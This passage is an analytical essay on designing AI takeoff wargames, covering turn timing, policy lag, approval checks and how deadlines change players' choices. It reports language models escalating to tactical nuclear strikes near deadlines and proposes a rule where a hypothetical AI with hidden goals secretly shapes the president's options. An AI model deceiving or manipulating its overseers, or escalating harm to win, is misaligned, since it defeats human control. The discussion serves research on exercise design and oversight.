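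Participants at the Army War College proposed a stronger version for a battle between a headquarters with AI and one without, according to Breaking Defense. The umpire would tell the side with AI where all the pieces are now, and the other side where they were a turn or two ago. Orders from the side with AI would take effect at once, while the other side's would take effect a turn or two later. A turn in this battle might represent hours.

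In a takeoff exercise, the same delay would be far too long. With one-month turns, a one-turn lag postpones everything the president does by a month, even a phone call, so an AI that would really have a few hours' advantage gets 30 days.

Letting the AI player order last causes a milder form of this distortion. The AI always responds after everyone else each month, so nobody can surprise it, even with an unannounced inspection. A designer could soften the rule by having everyone write orders at the same time, then letting the AI player change one of its own. The AI would still react faster than anyone else, but it couldn't adjust its whole plan in response.

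### Policies that run automatically

Some machines act too fast for anyone to play their decisions. Players can instead write a standing policy before the turn, like the standing instructions for a time jump, and the machine then applies it at its own speed. For example, a government might instruct its cyber defences to cut off any network that shows signs of an attack.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with language models in a US–China crisis game, where players started by setting the rules for using an AI-enabled weapon system. An earlier RAND wargame gave every country such systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who worked on the game, describes its setting as a future in which China dominates its region and the US, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed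 if machines make the decisions. They had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but Wong recalls that the game changed once the fighting killed people.

The full study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, came out the same year. RAND reports that players chose how much autonomy to give their systems partly to signal resolve, and that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. This was one game, so it shows that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is. People also decided how the imaginary machines would behave, and their choices presumably affected the result. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses a similar fear, that autonomous weapons could set off "flash wars" by accident.

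Standing policies can by themselves turn a minor incident into a war that neither government chose. If two countries each instruct their systems to answer any attack with one that is a step more severe, on a scale from 1 to 10, an incident at step 1 reaches step 10 after nine replies. The machines might need seconds for this, and the facilitator can work it out in about a minute. Players can learn from an exercise how their policies lead to war only if the facilitator applies those policies exactly as written.

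Following a standing policy too literally can also be a mistake. Perla and Markowitz describe an Air Force general, Link, whose team ended a day's play by telling the controllers to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight, the controllers moved the game forward by several weeks. The enemy marched off in another direction, and the general's aircraft spent those weeks bombing empty ground. No human air force would have done that, and an advanced AI wouldn't either, though a simple automated system might. The designer therefore has to decide how much judgment the simulated system uses before a facilitator can apply a standing policy on its behalf.

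### Language models as players and assistants

One option is to have an AI play the part of the AI system. Automated players date back to at least 1984, when *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis) described a RAND system for simulating world wars in which a program could take over any or all of the players. Such programs needed rules written in advance, whereas language models can play games in which the players may try anything.

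*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a program in which people or language models can fill any role, including the facilitator's. Hogan and Brennen tried it on a short exercise about responding to an AI incident, which takes a small group of people 20 minutes or more. The program finished in less than one minute on an ordinary graphics card. At that speed, a model could play 20 sub-turns while the president's team held a single discussion. A model can also keep to the values that the dice assign to it. When models played the leaders of two hostile countries, war broke out in 1 of 20 runs between two doves and in 14 of 20 between two hawks.

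Orders issued at machine speed may still be bad, or even impossible to carry out. *Age of LLM* (2026) pits language models against each other in a strategy game where each sees only part of the map. Between 1% and 9% of a model's orders broke the rules, for instance by referring to places it couldn't see or units it had already lost. The models with the most illegal orders reliably lost, although across all the models the link between illegal orders and losing was not statistically significant. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but for now a facilitator has to check the orders at human speed.

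Models may also behave too rationally. In a wargame about the defence of the Arctic, models played Russia using a simple description of its priorities and institutions. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, concludes that they tended to behave very rationally and could underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. This matters less if the model plays an AI than if it plays a president, but nobody knows how rational a misaligned superintelligence would be. NSI also wants the reasoning behind a model's decisions to be transparent. In a takeoff exercise, that reasoning should be visible to the facilitator but not to the other players.

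A language model doesn't solve Adler's problem, since today's models aren't superintelligent either, but it may be more useful as an assistant. A human player could decide the AI's goals and strategy, then have a model draft 20 detailed orders or hold several conversations at once in the AI's name. This would simulate some of the AI's speed and its ability to run many copies of itself.

Handing over goals in this way is difficult. Perla and Markowitz report an attempt to connect a fast simulation of whole military units with a slower one of individual soldiers and vehicles. The programmers struggled to turn a commander's intentions into instructions that the simulated troops would follow sensibly, and people repeatedly had to step in to interpret them. Language models interpret intentions much better than those programs did. But Perla and Markowitz also noticed that a computer-controlled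 officer is hard to question about why an attack failed. Players at a debrief will have similar questions for a model, and the explanation it gives may not be the real reason for its actions.

War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, objects more fundamentally that wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure and with incomplete information, and that adding AI without a clear purpose can produce bad analysis that looks precise. If a designer ran twenty fast games with models in every role, the resulting percentages would describe how models decide rather than how people do. Using a model only for the AI's role avoids most of this problem, because people still make the decisions under study.

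### A cyberattack played in two ways

Suppose an unknown attacker uses an AI to disable the control systems of American power companies. In this example, which uses invented numbers, four companies are down at midnight, and the number doubles every four hours. The president can stop the spread by ordering all power companies to disconnect their systems and run the grid by hand. After that, a defending AI can repair eight companies every four hours.

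In the first version, the whole day is one ordinary turn of 30 minutes, and the players give broad orders. The attacker orders its AI to spread as far as it can, and the president orders the companies to disconnect. Both orders apply to the same 24 hours, and nothing the players wrote determines when the president's order came, so the facilitator has to decide. Four companies are down if it came at midnight, 32 if it came at noon, and 256 if it came at the end of the day.

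The second version divides the day into six sub-turns. Each represents four hours and takes five minutes to play, so the session is no longer than before. The AI players act in every sub-turn. The human players can talk throughout, but they can give orders only at noon and midnight.

| Time | Companies down | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 4 | The attack begins |
| 4:00 | 8 | The defending AI reports the attack |
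| 8:00 | 16 | The president's team is still discussing it |
| Noon | 32 | The president orders companies to disconnect |
| 16:00 | 24 | Repairs begin to take effect |
| 20:00 | 16 | Repairs continue |
| Midnight | 8 | The turn ends |

The second version has a definite result, and the president's team gets worse news every five minutes, as a real team might. The attacker can also switch to a new kind of target after noon, which it couldn't do with only one order for the day.

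But the peak of 32 companies depends on the timetable. If the designer had let the president act at 8:00, the peak would have been 16, and at 16:00 it would have been 64. Players who leave convinced that governments are too slow for AI have partly learned what the designer assumed. The single-turn version involves the same assumption, but the facilitator makes it without stating it during the ruling. With sub-turns, the assumption is written in the rules, so a player who has worked in the White House can object that the president would have given the order sooner.

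A standing policy would change the result more than either version does. If the president had authorised the defending AI in advance to disconnect the companies, the attack would have stopped at 4:00 with eight of them down, and the AI would have repaired those by 8:00. This policy always looks wise in an exercise where every alarm is real, so the facilitator should also roll dice for false alarms. Players would then sometimes find that they had disconnected the country's power companies when there was no attack.

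### Different speeds for different work

With any of these rules, a single number for the AI's speed doesn't fit every task. Building work and experiments don't speed up just because the AI thinks faster. If everything ran 50 times as fast, the AI would finish in 22 days a chip factory that normally takes three years to build.

The facilitator can apply the bonus only to the thinking part of a job. Suppose a project takes people 30 days, of which they spend ten thinking, ten running experiments and ten waiting for approval. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast does the thinking in eight hours, but the project still takes just over 20 days, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need 20 days.

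Checking the AI's work also takes human time. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what the superhuman coder does in one. If "several" means three, a company's staff can check ten days' worth of work in a 30-day turn. The company's player must then slow the AI to a third of its speed, leave two-thirds of its work unchecked, or hand the checking to an older AI. The company in the scenario uses an older model, which keeps the workload manageable but is less intelligent than the system it supervises. An exercise could put this choice to the company's player every turn. Giving the AI player a simple bonus would leave out this direct consequence of machine speed.

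Adding too many delays would also be a mistake, because some decisive events take very little time. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies prepare for years to steal the leading American model, but copying it takes less than two hours. The facilitator should therefore ask what each order has to wait for, such as two governments agreeing to a treaty. A cyberattack that is ready to launch may not need any delay.

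## Representing institutions that deliberate at human speed

Players can pass a law faster than a real parliament could, even though they can't think as fast as a superintelligence. For example, the player acting as the US president says that every large training run now needs a licence, and the facilitator agrees. By the next turn the country has a licensing system, although nobody has drafted the bill, found the votes or hired the inspectors.

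The same player is also much too slow at getting through an institution's work. Teams in Intelligence Rising usually have two or three people, and in the session that Adler played, a president and a chief of staff represented the White House. Three people talking for half an hour do an hour and a half of work. A department of 1,000 officials working 40 hours a week does about 520,000 hours in three months. Most of those hours would go to matters that never come up in the exercise, but the officials can work on a cyberattack, a trade dispute and an AI bill at the same time, while the players have to take them one by one.

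A team of players representing a government does fewer things at once than the real government would, and does each one almost instantly rather than slowly. These two errors don't cancel out, and either can determine how an exercise ends.

Suppose testers report in July 2027 that the leading company's AI has been deceiving them. If the rules let the president ban further training with one sentence, the ban takes effect on 1 August, the exercise ends well, and the players may conclude that a government can safely wait for proof. If the rules instead allow two actions per quarter, the team may use both on a cyberattack and a blockade of Taiwan that happen in the same turn. Then nobody deals with the warning, the exercise ends in disaster, and the players conclude that governments can't cope with AI.

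### How long the EU AI Act took

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, shows roughly how much a player skips by passing a law in one sentence. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the months and turns are calculated from those dates.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Three-month turn |
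|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the law | 21 April 2021 | 0 | 1st |
| The Council, which represents the member states, agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 19 | 7th |
| The Council and the European Parliament reach a deal | 9 December 2023 | 32 | 11th |
| The law enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 | 14th |
| The first bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 | 16th |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models apply | 2 August 2025 | 51 | 18th |
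| The first duties for high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 79 | 27th |

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. In an exercise where each half-hour turn covers three months, players would need thirteen and a half hours to get from the proposal to the first of these duties.

Only about half of this time went into making the law. The other 40 months fall between its entry into force and the first high-risk duties. A facilitator who rolls dice for the vote and then puts the law into effect at once therefore leaves out about half the delay.

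The delay also differs between parts of the law. The rules for general-purpose models are probably the most relevant to a takeoff exercise, and they began to apply after 51 months. But their enforcement only began in August 2026, after 63 months.

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 too. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, delayed them by 16 months, and the EU passed it much faster than the Act. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, reached a deal with the Parliament on 7 May and gave final approval on 29 June. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July. That was four and a half months after the Council agreed its position, compared with almost 20 for the original law, and about eight months after the Commission's proposal in November 2025, compared with 39.

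The amendment was narrower than the original law, and it had a hard deadline. It entered into force six days before the duties it postponed would have started. Giving companies more time is probably also easier to agree on than giving them new duties. But the amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than seven months after the deal.

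A designer could reasonably allow eight months for a narrow amendment and more than three years for a new framework. These figures come from only two cases in one legislature, though, and a US president can issue an order without waiting for legislation.

### Policy lag in scenario time

Designers should specify the policy lag, the scenario time between an institution's decision and its effect, in days or months rather than turns. If laws take effect on the next turn, the lag is two years in Intelligence Rising and one month in an exercise with monthly turns.

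The facilitator can keep a calendar visible to everyone. If the president proposes a licensing law on 1 April 2027, the facilitator might write that it takes effect on 1 December and that companies need licences from 1 March 2028. Each time the scenario date moves forward, the facilitator reads out whatever has taken effect. The facilitator keeps secret orders on a separate calendar.

Even if the law took only eight months, like the Digital Omnibus, it would not enter into force until the start of December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. At the AI Act's pace of 39 months, it would enter into force in July 2030. Players who see these dates in the first turn may look for something quicker than a law, as a real government might.

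The AI Futures Project recommends a test that would catch such problems before anyone plays, which is to try to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail this test. Putting dates in the scenario shows whether a proposal would take effect in time to help.

A law can also change what companies do before it applies. A company that knows it will need a licence in March might hurry to finish training in February, or lobby for a delay. The facilitator should ask the company's player each turn how the company is responding to upcoming laws, because otherwise a law with a long lag has no effect in the exercise until its date arrives. That date can also move, as the high-risk duties show.

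### Action limits and staff work

Intelligence Rising limits teams to two policy actions per turn, which works out to one a year. This stops a team from issuing twenty orders at once, but it doesn't make any single order slower, and it makes handling several problems at the same time even harder.

A designer could instead limit only the decisions that need the president's personal attention. The president might make two a month, each of which starts a project that officials carry out with its own lag. A government that started in April could have ten projects under way by the end of August, none of which needs more of the president's time unless something goes wrong. This is closer to how a government works than allowing two actions that take effect immediately.

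The projects need their own limits, because otherwise the president could start a new inspectorate every month without running out of inspectors. The facilitator could limit each department to, say, three projects at a time, so that a fourth has to wait until one finishes.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players discuss courses of action "presented by their staffs", as Smith and colleagues put it, and don't have to invent every option themselves. A group can then weigh a serious response within an hour, as though officials had spent days preparing it. But the designer writes the options. If none of them involves pausing AI development, fewer players will think of a pause, and the exercise can't show whether real officials would have proposed one.

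### Approval checks and emergency powers

In the early, free-form version of Intelligence Rising, only time and imagination limited what players could do. Avin and colleagues suggested as a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening. If a government takes three such actions in a row, and each is independent of the others, the chance of that sequence is one in a thousand.

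In an approval check, the facilitator rolls to decide whether a plan overcomes institutional opposition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe extra checks in Intelligence Rising for when the US team tries to nationalise a company. These represent opposition in Congress or the company's legal challenges, with the legal challenge pitting the government's soft power against the company's. If a plan had to pass both checks, with a 60% chance at each, it would succeed 36% of the time.

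Allowing repeated attempts can greatly weaken a check. A team with a 36% chance of success per attempt that tried every month would succeed at least once in nine months 98% of the time (1 − 0.64⁹ ≈ 0.98). A six-month wait after each defeat would limit the team to two attempts in that period and lower its chance to 59%. Approval should also take time, since a legislature has to debate before it votes yes.

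Checks on government can influence what an exercise seems to show about different countries. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found complete nationalisation less common in the US than in China, and they think easier nationalisation helped China coordinate the development of safe AI. Making nationalisation harder in the US is reasonable, because Congress and the courts can stop a president. But the facilitators decided how much harder, and they didn't all resolve nationalisation in the same way, so some of China's advantage must come from their rulings.

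Emergency powers let a government skip some of the checks. One example is the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as a way for US agencies to take control of companies critical to national security. Players very rarely used it because, according to the facilitators, the companies had gained enough soft and economic power by late in the game to avoid it.

If emergency powers were fast and had no drawbacks, players would have little reason to use anything else. A designer might rule that an emergency order takes effect in three days but lowers public trust, has a one in three chance of being suspended by a court after a month, and lapses after 90 days unless the legislature approves it. These drawbacks have to take effect before the exercise ends if they are to influence players. In an exercise that ends on 31 December, the 90-day limit hardly matters for an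 order issued in October, because the order lapses only around the end of play. Lower trust could matter immediately, for instance by making the next vote harder to win.

Governments may also lose time working out whether they face an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government lost its leverage over the first developer.

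Without clear triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance. An exercise could let a government use an early action to set such a threshold, for example that attacks on three hospitals in a week count as a national emergency. If the threshold is met, the government's emergency powers become available immediately. Without a threshold, some of the government's half-hour would first go to persuading the other ministers.

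Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly suggest that real governments prepare the option of nationalisation early, with ample safeguards, so that leaders can use it at short notice.

### Slow governments in Intelligence Rising

Facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw government teams react to problems much more often than prevent them. Even when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing radically transformative AI, some government players were still working on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons. Players also struggled to think of inventive regulations. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals.

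Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that slow policy nearly always made the world less stable. In their example, stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, which they attribute mainly to unaddressed problems from new AI products or to hostile actions between the US and China. Slow regulation is therefore not the only cause.

The designers built the game so that companies outpace governments that don't act early, so how far stability falls depends partly on how many problems the game creates and how many actions governments have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new AI products cause five problems per turn, and each lowers stability by one point unless a government uses an action to deal with it. With two actions each per turn, the US and China can deal with four problems. Even if they use every action this way, stability falls from 7 to 3 in four turns. With three actions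 each, they could keep it at 7.

How players used their actions is better evidence. The US team gets eight policy actions in four turns. If it uses two on AI and six on elections and Taiwan, the players' priorities are at least partly to blame for weak regulation. If it uses all eight on AI and still falls behind, the more likely cause is the limit on actions or the pace of AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report these counts, but a facilitator could easily record them. However, government players kept working on misinformation while companies pursued radically transformative AI, which suggests that priorities were part of the problem.

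It's less clear whether real officials would have done the same. The groups that arranged games were mostly AI companies, think tanks, courses and student groups. At most three of the 38, listed only as "other", could have been government bodies. Most games included people who knew a lot about AI, but probably few who had run a ministry. The players' lack of invention might also be weak evidence about governments, since two players with half an hour and no staff would struggle to invent good regulation in any field.

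Senior officials played the European exercises, and the format didn't limit them to two actions. The officials also had trouble acting quickly, and they found international negotiations too slow for the crisis. RAND and its partners had designed the crisis to be hard to handle, so these results don't measure how slow governments are. But they make it less likely that the slowness in Intelligence Rising came only from its rules or its inexperienced players.

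### Letting governments buy speed

A government in a takeoff would also have AI advisers, which could draft a bill overnight or compare a thousand possible responses to a cyberattack. According to Girven, players in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario saw a need for rapid analysis of AI threats and for the ability to act on compressed timescales. AI advisers might well provide the analysis, but acting on it would still require votes, negotiations and people willing to accept the result.

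Suppose a law takes eight months to pass, of which officials spend three on analysis and drafting. If AI advisers cut those three months to two weeks, the law still takes five and a half months. A legislature could also let AI negotiate the details, but its members would presumably still want to understand the bill before voting on it.

An exercise could let the government use one policy action to gain this speed. Security checks and installation might take two months, after which the advisers would shorten the drafting stage of every new law. A government that ordered them on 1 April could start a law on 1 June and have it in force by mid-November instead of the following February. If it ordered them on 1 July, a law started on 1 September would come into force in mid-February 2028, after superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. Players would therefore have to decide before they knew how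 much they needed the advisers.

The purchase should carry a risk as well as a price. The officials in the European exercises had no trustworthy way to evaluate the AI model themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. Advisers from the same company could make that dependence worse. If the dice have given the AI goals of its own, the facilitator could let the AI player secretly write one of the three options that staff give the president to choose from each turn.

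The government could reduce this risk by having people check the advisers' work, which might add a month to each law. It could also use an older model that its own experts had tested, and accept worse advice. To find out how much the advisers matter, a designer could give them to only some groups and keep the scenario and lags the same for all. If governments with trustworthy advisers still act too late, the designer could then shorten either the time for votes or the time for putting laws into effect, and see which change helps them act in time.

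## How deadlines and short turns change players' decisions

Realistic delays for laws and inspections don't guarantee realistic decisions, because the players themselves are short of time. Suppose the teams playing the US and China are still arguing over a treaty at 4:20, and the facilitator will collect their orders at 4:30. Everyone knows this is the last turn. In the scenario, it ends on 31 December, the day an American company plans to release a superintelligent AI.

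Ten-minute turns rush the players. The release date is a deadline inside the scenario, and real leaders would face it too. Knowing which turn is last affects only the players, since real leaders would have to live with the results in January, after the game ends.

A designer can relieve each of these pressures separately. Giving players another half-hour to talk would reduce the hurry, setting the release date in March would move the deadline, and continuing play into January would remove the known last turn. If all three pressures are present and the treaty fails, nobody can tell which one caused the failure.

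Turns that cover less scenario time don't make players hurry if the turns last just as long at the table. In the shrinking version of the four-hour timetable, the final turn covers only ten days, but players still have half an hour for it. However, players who get the timetable in advance know which turn is the last.

### Why a known last turn weakens cooperation

Suppose the US and China have agreed to slow down AI research, and each secretly decides every turn whether to keep the agreement. Each side scores 3 points per turn if both keep it and 1 point if both break it. If only one side breaks it, that side scores 5 and the other 0. Game theorists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

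On the last turn, each side does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. A side that breaks it scores 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it too. Nobody can retaliate afterwards, so both break it. On the turn before, both sides expect this. Keeping the agreement won't earn them any cooperation later, so they break it then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, back to the first.

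If nobody knows which turn is the last, players can't reason backward from it. Let p be the chance of another turn, and suppose each side keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, then never cooperates again. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 points a turn for as long as the game lasts, or 3/(1 − p) on average. Breaking it is worth 5 points now and 1 point in each later turn, or 5 + p/(1 − p) on average. With these scores, the agreement can survive if p is at least 1/2, because keeping it is then worth at least as much as breaking it.

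Real players may not reason back from the last turn to the first. That reasoning requires each side to be sure that the other will follow it too, and some players will keep a promise because they think their character would. Players are therefore probably more likely to break promises in the last turn or two than in the first.

The last turn of a takeoff exercise may partly reflect a real situation. If superintelligence gives one country a decisive advantage, the other can't retaliate afterwards, so an exercise that ends at that moment gives players much the same incentives as real leaders. Those incentives are artificial if the exercise ends only because the scheduled time has run out.

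### Nuclear crises with and without deadlines

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared games with and without deadlines, using the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as players. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the US and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

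Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, with 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike, but showed the models only the descriptions.

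Under the rules, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a five-point lead won the game outright. A model's win rate therefore partly measures how willing it was to escalate.

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns. The models knew the deadline, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. The win counts in the table leave out games between copies of the same model.

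| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, wins | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, wins | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, wins | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2, average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average action | 183 | 180 |
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |

GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in deadline games. A score of 175 means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, while 900 lies between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning before destroying them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games.

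Half the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, including two that ended exactly on it. In one game, over mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

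Claude's behaviour barely changed between the two kinds of game, with a median peak of about 850 in both. Three of its four losses in deadline games were to GPT-5.2. Its win rate therefore seems to have fallen mainly because GPT-5.2, previously passive, began to fight. A facilitator who sees a team do worse under a deadline shouldn't assume that the team is playing differently.

The experiment didn't test the effect of hurry, because nobody was waiting for the models to finish. It also can't fully separate the effect of a deadline in the scenario from that of a known last turn, since each deadline game stopped when its deadline arrived. Payne mentions early rounds of one scenario, First Strike, in which the deadline wasn't enforced. GPT-5.2 held back in those rounds even though it was told that its survival depended on striking first. This suggests that the enforced ending mattered more than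 the urgent story, but Payne gives no separate results for those rounds.

The open-ended games also had a known last turn, the fortieth. How near the end is may matter more than whether players know when it will come. By strict backward reasoning, cooperation should collapse whether the last turn is the twelfth or the fortieth, but when GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. On the fortieth turn of a game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would only move nuclear weapons forward, but then threatened to destroy the enemy's cities.

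### Other explanations for the change

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment can't fully isolate their effect. Payne still thinks time explains most of the change, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

The scenarios also differed a lot in other ways, though. The open-ended ones were about keeping allies' trust and a rising power challenging a declining one. Two of the four deadline scenarios were much more threatening. In First Strike, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. In Regime Survival, they read that defeat would end their nation's independence and that they had to consider all options. A model might use nuclear weapons after reading either of these, even if it had unlimited turns.

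The three all-out nuclear wars are weak evidence about the effect of deadlines, because only one, on turn 19 of 20 in Regime Survival, came near the end. In First Strike, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on turn 4, and GPT-5.2 reached it on turn 5, ten turns before the deadline.

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Under Payne's accident rule, any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe.

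The games over mining rights are better evidence that the deadline mattered, because nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 still peaked at 450 to 725 in them, compared with 125 to 450 in open-ended games. It peaked at 725 to 1,000 in the two survival scenarios, so both the deadline and the threat to survival may have contributed. But GPT-5.2 played only two games over mining rights, and their rules also spelled out that whoever held more territory at the deadline would win all the minerals.

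Threatening language alone can make some models more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested this by adding phrases to its questions. With phrases classed as "existential and high-payload", DeepSeek chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 24% of its answers, up from 16%. Claude's share rose from 9.6% to 10.7%, which was not statistically significant.

The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, this would happen about 3% of the time, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, while five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest model overall. Easier opponents can't explain the whole change, though, because its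 record against Claude alone went from 0–3 in open-ended games to 3–0 in deadline games.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may respond differently to deadlines.

### Changing the objective instead of the deadline

A player's objective may matter as much as the deadline. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame they ran with AI players, in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only after the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

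League and Dawson suggest that escalation in such games may come from the objectives rather than from the models' character. They ran each version only a few times, which they say is not enough to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they don't know which difference mattered.

Their explanation could account for part of Payne's result. The game over mining rights had a deadline, but its rules also specified exactly what players had to achieve by then. The open-ended scenarios had no comparable rule, and a model could reasonably put avoiding nuclear war ahead of gaining territory.

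League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model. They would vary whether players have a set objective and whether they choose moves from a list, but not the deadline. To separate the two explanations, the test would need four groups:

| | No announced end | Known last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Players must win the territory | Group 3 | Group 4 |

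All four groups should have the same briefing, the same moves and no accidents. The researchers should compare only the first 15 turns of each game, because a longer game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons. If objectives cause the escalation, groups 3 and 4 should both use more nuclear weapons than the other two. If the known last turn causes it, groups 2 and 4 should use more, mostly in the final turns. Both causes could contribute, or a known last turn might matter only to players with objectives.

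With 100 runs per group, each comparison would be between two sets of 200 runs, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 10 percentage points. In another version, the mining permits could expire on turn 10 while play continued to turn 15, so players would have a deadline in the scenario but could still suffer retaliation afterwards. If they escalated on turn 10 anyway, a known last turn couldn't be the only reason.

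### Rushed agreements in Intelligence Rising

Even a clear result from this test would apply only to the model tested. People might react quite differently to a deadline, and the models in Payne's games behaved in ways that make them a doubtful guide to human behavior. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concession options. League and Dawson think machine decisions are also worth studying, but they share the view in War on the Rocks that we mainly learn about the models from games played only by AI.

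Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when human players in Intelligence Rising raced to build advanced AI, they often ended up negotiating near the end of the game, and that under time pressure they usually failed to find terms both governments could accept. When teams did draft an agreement in a hurry, someone often broke it, which led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes.

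In the few games with a treaty to slow AI development or pursue it jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. The facilitator indicated how easy cheating would be, based on how much work had gone into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity tried to cheat.

Cheating can be common even when most players are trustworthy. If each of a treaty's four parties independently has an 80% chance of complying, at least one will cheat 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). The secret question may also encourage cheating, since it reminds every team of the option just when retaliation is least likely.

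The facilitators also observed that no team ever delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. A known last turn could help explain this. A team that delays its release for six months on the last turn never releases, because the game ends first. A real company could wait six months and still have a product. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and many teams may have refused to wait simply because they feared their rivals.

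The games can't show how much time pressure affected players' decisions, because in the final negotiations advanced AI was also about to arrive and the game was about to end. Teams still negotiating at that point may also have trusted each other less from the start, which would explain why they hadn't reached an agreement earlier. The findings are the facilitators' impressions, and there was no comparison group with more time.

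Hermann (1969) argues in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* that most studies describe one crisis in detail and so are little help in understanding the next. Hermann likens a crisis to the stimulus in a psychology experiment and the leaders' decision to the response. An experiment on time pressure would give every group the same crisis and vary only the minutes they had to discuss it, or only whether they knew which turn was the last.

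Testing whether knowing the last turn changes how often treaties fail would require many groups. If the designers of Intelligence Rising had announced the last turn in 21 of their 43 games and hidden it in the other 22, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of 25 percentage points in the failure rate. Only a difference of about 30 points or more would have been hard to attribute to chance.

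### Hiding the last turn

A facilitator can hide which turn will be last by rolling a die to decide. In a session with time for six turns, the facilitator might roll after the third, fourth and fifth turns, and end the game on a 1 or a 2. Each roll gives a two-thirds chance of another turn, which is enough to sustain the agreement in the earlier example.

The drawback is that games would last only 4.4 turns on average, and a third of them would end after the third turn. With the shrinking timetable, those games would stop at the end of October and miss the superintelligence in December. Another 30% would still reach the sixth turn, which players would recognise as the last because the session was almost over.

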